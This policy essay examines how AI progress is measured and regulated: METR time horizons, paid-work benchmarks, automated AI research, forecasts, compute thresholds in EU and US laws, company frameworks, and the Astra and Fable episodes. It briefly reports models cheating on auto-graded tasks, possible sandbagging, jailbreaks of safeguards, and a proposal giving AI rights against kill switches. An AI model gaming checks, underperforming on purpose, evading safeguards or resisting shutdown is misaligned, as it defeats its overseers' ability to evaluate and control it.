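*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The leading model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded figures for a series of models.

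| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is much less certain than the others. METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that it would fail. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

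The growth rate is better established. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more tasks, reports a doubling time of 197 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a later correction brought the second figure to 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. At that pace, horizons grow about sevenfold in a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in those times could more than double or halve the horizons.

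This matters to anyone who wants to use a horizon as a threshold. A law might, for example, apply once machines can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 hours. The error bars on Opus 4.6's horizon run from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 129 days, a trend starting at 66 hours crossed the threshold in July 2026, while one starting at 5 hours won't cross it until November 2027.

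Outsiders have estimated horizons for newer models from other benchmarks. According to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and warned that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

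### Clean tasks and messy jobs

The tasks come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several powers of ten. A single number for AI's abilities would therefore have to average tasks that take people minutes with tasks that take them weeks.

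METR also chose tasks that a program can mark, and few jobs consist of such tasks. Lee points out that real tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that goals shift, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the work well. When METR scored machines' work as a whole instead of using automatic checks, the results were substantially worse. Automatic marking also rewards cheating. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes illegitimate.

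The long tasks, which determine the horizons of the newest models, have two further weaknesses. There are few of them, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that METR more often had to guess how long people would take to complete them.

Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for machines. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a modest improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took much more, although both are tenfold increases. Equal proportional increases in task length don't always reflect equal gains in ability.

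Models now easily do the tasks that GPT-4 failed, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. The objections mostly count against using the chart to predict when models will replace human workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart as evidence that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR denies that an 8-hour horizon would mean this, and compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who know nothing about the project.

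The November update added some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are easiest to train on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so it isn't surprising that they do worse on tasks that require judgement.

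### Tests on paid work

Two benchmarks come closer to the charter's definition because they use work that professionals do for a living. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experienced professionals compare a machine's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 did so in 83 per cent.

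The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 freelance projects, such as animations, architectural plans and small games, and evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best system at launch completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) still put the failure rate on remote freelance projects at more than 95 per cent. Both figures predate the models released in the second half of 2026.

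In the spring of 2026, machines did at least as well as people most of the time on GDPval, one test of paid work, but could do almost none of the freelance projects in another. In GDPval, the machine receives the necessary background and has to produce a single product. The freelance projects are longer and have more parts that can go wrong. If a project had 16 independent parts and the machine did each acceptably 83 per cent of the time, all 16 would be acceptable in only about 5 per cent of projects (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). The charter's phrase "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" could refer to the parts or to the whole projects.

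An employer also cares what the work costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and a machine achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the machine is the better buy. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, most of it on ideas that fail. Six AI models, given budgets of up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. Only two made real progress, GPT-5.5 with about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 with about 1.5 per cent.

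### Automating AI research

Many forecasters now treat the automation of AI research as the most important threshold. Unlike a machine that can do a lawyer's job, one that can do an AI researcher's job makes next year's machines better, which could set off the intelligence explosion that Good and de Garis expected. Automating AI research doesn't require general intelligence, since a system could be superb at designing neural networks without being able to do a nurse's job.

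In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had achieved an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

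Two months later OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can turn these into rough time horizons by drawing a logistic curve through the two points for each month. The 50 per cent horizon rises from about 51 minutes to 2 hours and 13 minutes, doubling roughly every five months, which is close to METR's pace. But the 80 per cent horizon only rises from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are crude, because each curve rests on only two points and 16 minutes lies well outside the range of the data. If the pattern is real, OpenAI's agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones.

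Naam reaches a similar result from fuller data. At 80 per cent success, he estimates a horizon of 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He concludes that the famous charts are "badly misleading" about real work. Part of the gap arises because horizons are measured in human working time, and a specialist who knows the code may need only a tenth of the time that METR's freelancers would. That would still leave a factor of three or four, which messier work could plausibly explain.

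The October figures may also overstate the agents' progress. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers hand over. People learn which tasks their tools do well and assign them more of those, so success rates rise even if the tools stay the same.

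The agents' success also depended on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that finished work often contained mistakes that took people considerable effort to fix. Most of the ideas still came from people. The researchers who ran the main training of GPT-6 Astra credited humans with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had worked out ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

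METR studied Anthropic's research from the inside for 11 weeks. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but outsiders cannot fully check its reasoning because Anthropic removed sensitive evidence before publication. One of its co-founders said publicly that the details could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

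Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on themselves. Those who used the strongest internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive. They may have exaggerated, but the two figures are compatible. If AI makes half of the research process 12 times faster and leaves the other half alone, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8 times.

The slow half soon takes up nearly all of the time. Whether the loop runs away therefore depends on how much of the remaining work machines can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of them, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who believes that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" line in its safety rules.

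### When would a company rather fire its people?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario "AI 2027", defines its milestones by what a company would choose. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI that, working alone, the company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

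These definitions avoid arguments about what intelligence is, but no company actually faces the choice, so we have to ask people what they would do. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and their median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. An answer of 100 per cent would put them roughly at the first milestone. But the question would still be hypothetical, and the researchers answering it would presumably expect to keep their own jobs.

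The group used to forecast when the automated coder would arrive by extending METR's trend, which meant guessing how long a horizon the coder would need. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group doubted whether any finite horizon would correspond to the milestone.

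The group's forecast dates have moved a long way in both directions. In December 2025, its model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

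METR's study of Anthropic was the largest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. The forecasts may have been too cautious, or the new measurement may be off. Several of their simpler methods also gave 2027, but most of these extended recent trends in the same few companies, so they are only partly independent of one another.

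Other forecasts are worded more loosely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027, according to MIT FutureTech.

| Milestone | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Median of mid-2028 |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI, September 2026 | Target of March 2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably 2027 |
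| Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Better than almost all humans at almost everything | Dario Amodei | Possibly shortly after 2027 |
| Superintelligence | AI Futures Project, December 2025 | 2034 |

A superhuman AI researcher would be harder to build than an automated coder, but its forecast date is earlier because the same group made that forecast seven months later.

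Forecast dates for AGI would depend on the definition even if everyone made their forecasts on the same day. Suppose that machines overtake people at an even rate, one occupation at a time, over the 20 years from 2028 to 2047. If the occupations are equally valuable, machines would meet the charter's standard of "most" work early in 2038. A definition that required "every" occupation would put AGI almost ten years later, and a single profession that took longer to automate could delay it further.

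The dates also depend on how quickly success in AI research would spread to other work. Lifland and colleagues think that automated researchers could soon produce machines that can do almost everything else. Someone who thinks that AI will be slow to learn the skills used in hospitals, courts and laboratories, however fast the software improves, could accept 2027 for AI research and still expect other work to take decades.

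## Lines drawn by laws, companies and proposed bans

Laws need a more precise threshold than forecasts of "AGI" do, because a company must know in advance whether a law applies to the model it is about to train. Legislators have mostly chosen a quantity that can be audited. Companies have instead described specific dangerous capabilities a model might have. Hardly anyone has tried to specify a level of general intelligence, except in proposals to ban superintelligence.

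### A billion neurons or a trillion connections

Paquette (2020), in *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence*, proposed a minimum set of rights for any system with "strong intelligence" and more than 1 billion neurons or 1 trillion connections. These would include the rights to survive, to mix with its peers, to avoid suffering and to make its own decisions. Kill switches and sealed test environments would violate these rights. Unlike de Garis's "humanly safe" limit, which would protect people from machines, this threshold would protect the machines.

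Paquette put the line slightly above the intelligence of pets and far below ours. By de Garis's figures for the brain, it comes to 1 per cent of our neurons and 0.1 per cent of our connections. The two counts don't match each other. In a machine wired like a human brain, with 10,000 connections per neuron, a trillion connections would need only

10¹² ÷ 10⁴ = 10⁸ neurons,

which is a tenth of the limit for neurons. It also matters which neurons we count. A dog has roughly half a billion in its cortex but about two billion in its whole brain.

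Paquette argued that if intelligence works on the same principles at every scale, there has to be a threshold between tools and living organisms. This doesn't follow, because if the principles are the same from a worm to a person, we should expect intelligence to increase gradually, with no obvious place to draw a line.

The condition of "strong intelligence" excludes more machines than the numerical requirements do. Paquette uses the term for systems that can form new connections, as a child's brain does when she learns a new concept. Adjusting the strength of existing connections, which is how developers train neural networks, counts only as "weak" intelligence. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has just over a trillion parameters, the nearest thing in a language model to connections. It meets the numerical requirement but would get no rights, because it can't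 form new connections.

### Training compute in three laws

Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York set their thresholds by training compute. All three laws impose duties on developers, and none bans a model for being too large.

| Law | Line | Main duties above the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, guard it against theft | Duties began in August 2025; the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 |
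| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |

These rules may change. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed writing the California and New York laws, and a similar one from Illinois, into federal law, which would override the state laws.

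The attraction of compute is that a developer knows the figure before training begins. For most language models, a good estimate is

6 × adjustable numbers × words or word-pieces of training text.

Running enough chips to reach California's line also produces invoices and electricity bills that a company's accountants would notice. If each of 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ per second and reach the line after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

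The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating general intelligence. It covers models that show "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed the most advanced models. Developers can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can give a model below the threshold the same classification. The Act therefore treats compute as evidence of general ability but also allows other evidence.

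California's law also applies only to models built for general use, but it covers specific disasters. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user, which was de Garis's criterion in 1990.

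### When the smaller model wins

In 2022 a DeepMind team compared two of its own language models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Chinchilla had a quarter as many adjustable numbers but learned from more than four times as much text:

Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP

Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The totals are nearly the same, but Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on a broad test of academic subjects and Gopher scored 60. Gopher has four times as many connections, so a count like Paquette's would have ranked it higher.

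A model can also outperform one that took more compute to train. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it released six months earlier, although GPT-5 is much better at mathematics and programming. Developers had learned to get more out of the later stages of training, when a model practises on problems with checkable answers. They can also improve a finished model's results by letting it think for longer. o3 scored almost 12 points higher on the ARC puzzles when it used 172 times as much computing to solve them, with no change in its training compute.

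Any fixed compute threshold becomes more permissive over time, because reaching a given level of performance takes less and less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed halves about every eight months, which amounts to a tenfold fall in roughly 27 months. If that pace continues, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP with only 10²⁵ a little over two years later, and would have no obligations under California's law.

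The laws' defenders can reply that a compute threshold only has to identify which developers to watch. A company that crosses it with a harmless model loses some staff time writing reports, which is tolerable. The Commission can also move the European threshold, and California has told its technology department to review the definitions every year. This is a good defence of using compute to decide who must file reports, but it wouldn't justify leaving a model unexamined because it took little compute to train.

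### The companies' lists of dangerous abilities

The leading companies' own rules start from the harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability, with two thresholds for each.

| Ability | "High" | "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make one without human intervention |
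| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or attacks such targets in new ways when given only a goal |
| AI research | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or produces a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

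Under OpenAI's framework, a model that crosses a High line in biology or hacking needs strong safeguards before release. If a model crosses a Critical line, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework is meant to prevent disasters that kill or badly injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, while California's law sets a lower threshold of 50 people killed or badly injured.

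General intelligence is not on the list, so a model could surpass every lawyer, translator and historian without crossing any of these lines. A specialised program that designed viruses would cross one. AI research is a partial exception, because the danger lies in the other abilities that automated researchers might soon produce. OpenAI sets no separate thresholds for the abilities closest to de Garis's "beyond our control", which are a model's capacity to copy itself, resist being shut down or undermine its safeguards. It treats these as a subject for further research.

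OpenAI's biology threshold sensibly measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI compared each model with the previous year's, each release might add only a little help, and novices could eventually become able to make a weapon without any single release counting as meaningful help.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy distinguishes known biological and chemical weapons from new ones. It also covers AI that greatly speeds up research and AI with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, but it has no formal threshold for hacking. In that version, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to stop training, regardless of what competitors did, whenever safeguards fell behind. The September 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, hacking, AI research and harmful manipulation.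 The company tests models for early warning signs, and it reviews the case for safety before releasing one that has reached a critical level.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind draw the line for AI research in different places. OpenAI's Critical line is a fivefold acceleration sustained for several months. Anthropic's is roughly a doubling, or two years of past progress in one. Google DeepMind's is progress that accelerates "substantially". METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic is therefore close to Anthropic's line but far below OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but the gap between twofold and fivefold is too large for that to explain.

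Companies also have to decide when a model has crossed a line. A model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can, but one that fails may have been given poor tools or may have underperformed on purpose. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's lower biology threshold. This approach rightly requires evidence that a model is below the threshold, but a company that always followed it would soon be treating every new model as dangerous. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, company leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

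### Astra crosses a line

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced the first model to reach Critical in any category. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also got a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits. Astra might have seen the flaws used in that test during training, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones, and it did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

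The evidence better fits the half of the Critical definition that covers a model able to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. The UK AI Security Institute tested something very similar three months later. The other half requires "many" critical systems, and the evidence covers only one browser and one operating system.

The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. It told the models what to obtain but gave them no hints. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according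 to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that GPT-6.2 succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the institute thinks the findings support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is at least 78 per cent (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). But this rate applies to only one network, and 12 more runs against it would be very weak evidence of how many other networks the model could compromise.

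It is debatable whether the network was "hardened". It had automated defences, but no staff were watching for intruders, the testers had switched off one important Windows protection, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The institute had also disabled the models' own safeguards. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It is still reasonable to accept the Critical rating, because a threshold that developers could apply only after an attack on a fully staffed real company would be useless as a warning.

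OpenAI paused only some of its frontier training, for two weeks, after another of its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It held back some larger training runs for longer, restarted the main one on 28 August, and announced the Critical rating four days later. By then it had concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release, with tighter limits on access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

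This is consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it, set the standard for the safeguards and judged that they met it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was also rewriting the framework as its models approached the thresholds. There may be good reasons to revise a document that partly dates from 2023, but it would be more reassuring if somebody outside OpenAI had to approve the new version.

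The safeguards are also hard for outsiders to judge. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful hacking requests that used tricks to get past its training, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

This shows why refusals alone would not be enough, but it is not an estimate of the real danger, because OpenAI has other defences, including systems that monitor conversations and apply stricter limits to high-risk accounts. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

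### Nineteen days without Fable

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told US officials to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The order does not specify the threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it. Developers can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share such a model with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence.

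Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Fable returned after nineteen days. In July, the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported that Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions.

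The government's order came after researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way round Fable's safeguards, so that it would do hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed. If they were right, Fable's abilities cannot explain why the government singled it out. A threshold based on capability would also have missed the event that prompted the order, because the safeguards had failed but the models were no more capable on 12 June than the day before.

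Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It received approval for a broad launch in July. Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner wrote for the Center for American Progress, argues that Anthropic's treatment is an implicit threat to any company that declines to volunteer. The Center often criticizes the Trump administration, but a company that had just seen a competitor lose its main product would recognize the threat.

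Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that the administration would not publish the framework, including its thresholds. Secrecy keeps developers from training a model to score just below the thresholds, but it also keeps them from planning releases around them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules for encryption have long used published limits, such as key length in bits, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She suggests publishing a measure of compute or ability so that developers know when to expect a review, while keeping the detailed tests classified.

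A government can withdraw a model only if somebody still controls it. The National Law Review notes that companies can download the leading Chinese models and run them anywhere. If one of these models had the same weakness as Fable, a letter to its developer would not remove the copies already downloaded.

### Banning superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It describes superintelligence in terms of general intelligence, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

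This is a clear goal but a poor test, because nobody can give a machine essentially all cognitive tasks, and a ban on development has to apply before there is a machine to test. The description would also leave out a machine that surpassed every mathematician, hacker and virologist but often failed at easy questions, however dangerous it was. The statement's supporters can fairly answer that it is a call for a law and that the details can come later, but those details would include what to measure.

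One group has tried to supply them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, place those above 10²² under monitoring, and require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip in 2023. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 16 of these chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵. They would reach the two limits after

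10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, and

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 160 million seconds, or 5 years.

In under three weeks, an unregistered group of chips could therefore finish a run that requires monitoring, but it would need years to finish one that breaks the ban.

The treaty's cap is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the treaty would ban training a similar model by the same methods. Nobody thinks GPT-4 was superintelligent. The drafters set the cap far below any level they expected to be dangerous because they don't know where that level is and because training methods keep improving. For the same reason, the draft restricts research into more efficient training. A future study like Chinchilla would be illegal even if it used very little compute. Enforcing this would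 mean monitoring what researchers study as well as what they buy, the kind of intrusion de Garis expected once a person could build an artilect in a basement.

In the US Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Casar demanding a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control". That description is nearly the same as de Garis's 1990 definition of an artilect, and it would be just as hard to apply.

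### A speed limit

Dario Amodei rejects a ban. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), he proposes that companies assess an advanced model's risks before training it or using it internally, and that they meet safety standards before advancing further. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block models that fail safety tests. His earlier proposal named four risks to test for: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Like the companies' frameworks, his tests cover specific dangers and don't require a definition of AGI.

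His most unusual proposal is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help to build its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety research. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a chain of models, each helping to build the next, to about four generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 14-day wait 26. Such a wait would slow an intelligence explosion without requiring anyone to set a limit on how intelligent a model can be.

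The rule would still need a threshold, because not every small update can start a 90-day wait. Anthropic applies its own rule to models that advance the frontier. A company could avoid such a rule by making many improvements, each too small to count, unless the law compared each new model with the last one that had completed the wait. Someone would then have to measure the difference, using tests that companies would have strong reasons to dispute.

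David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, had already answered Amodei's first essay in September. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports that he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, since they were at the frontier and needed no one's permission. He suspected they wanted rules to protect them from competitors, and when the November plan appeared he called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026).

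A company that considers its own next model too dangerous can fairly be challenged to slow down, and Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, and an agreement between competitors to slow down may break competition law. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

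Sacks's suspicion about the rules is harder to dismiss. He says that METR, a likely evaluator, has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties matter if the evaluator has to judge whether a rival's model is "much stronger" or "unacceptably risky". They would matter much less if it only had to add up training compute, but then a rival with a more efficient method could build a more dangerous model without having to wait.

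## What made AI a political issue, 2023 to 2026

While Amodei and Sacks argued about slowing AI down, most Americans already wanted it to slow down. In October 2026, 64 per cent told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that AI was developing "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Another 27 per cent thought the pace was "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow".

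AI was widely debated in American politics by the end of 2026, but only part of the debate was about de Garis's question of whether anyone should build minds that surpass ours. People can want slower AI without caring whether humans or machines are in charge. They may dislike a nearby data centre, or worry about their jobs, fraud, or what chatbots tell their children. De Garis might still take their support for slower AI as confirmation of his view.

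### Data centres and jobs

Voters have been clearest about data centres, the buildings that house the computers. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed having one nearby, with 48 per cent of all respondents strongly opposed. On 18 July the conservative campaign group Humans First coordinated 142 protests in 42 states, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. People near the sites complained about noise, water and electricity bills. In the November midterm elections, voters across 10 states went against data centres in 44 of the 45 ballot questions for which counts are complete, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*.

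The 44 results are weaker evidence of national opinion than they seem. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some only dealt with approvals or zoning. Voters might also have opposed a warehouse that was as noisy and used as much power. But opposition was also linked to views of AI itself. In exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one.

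Job loss is the most common worry about AI. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, 64 per cent feared it. Far fewer fear for their own jobs. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27 per cent of workers worry that technology will make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

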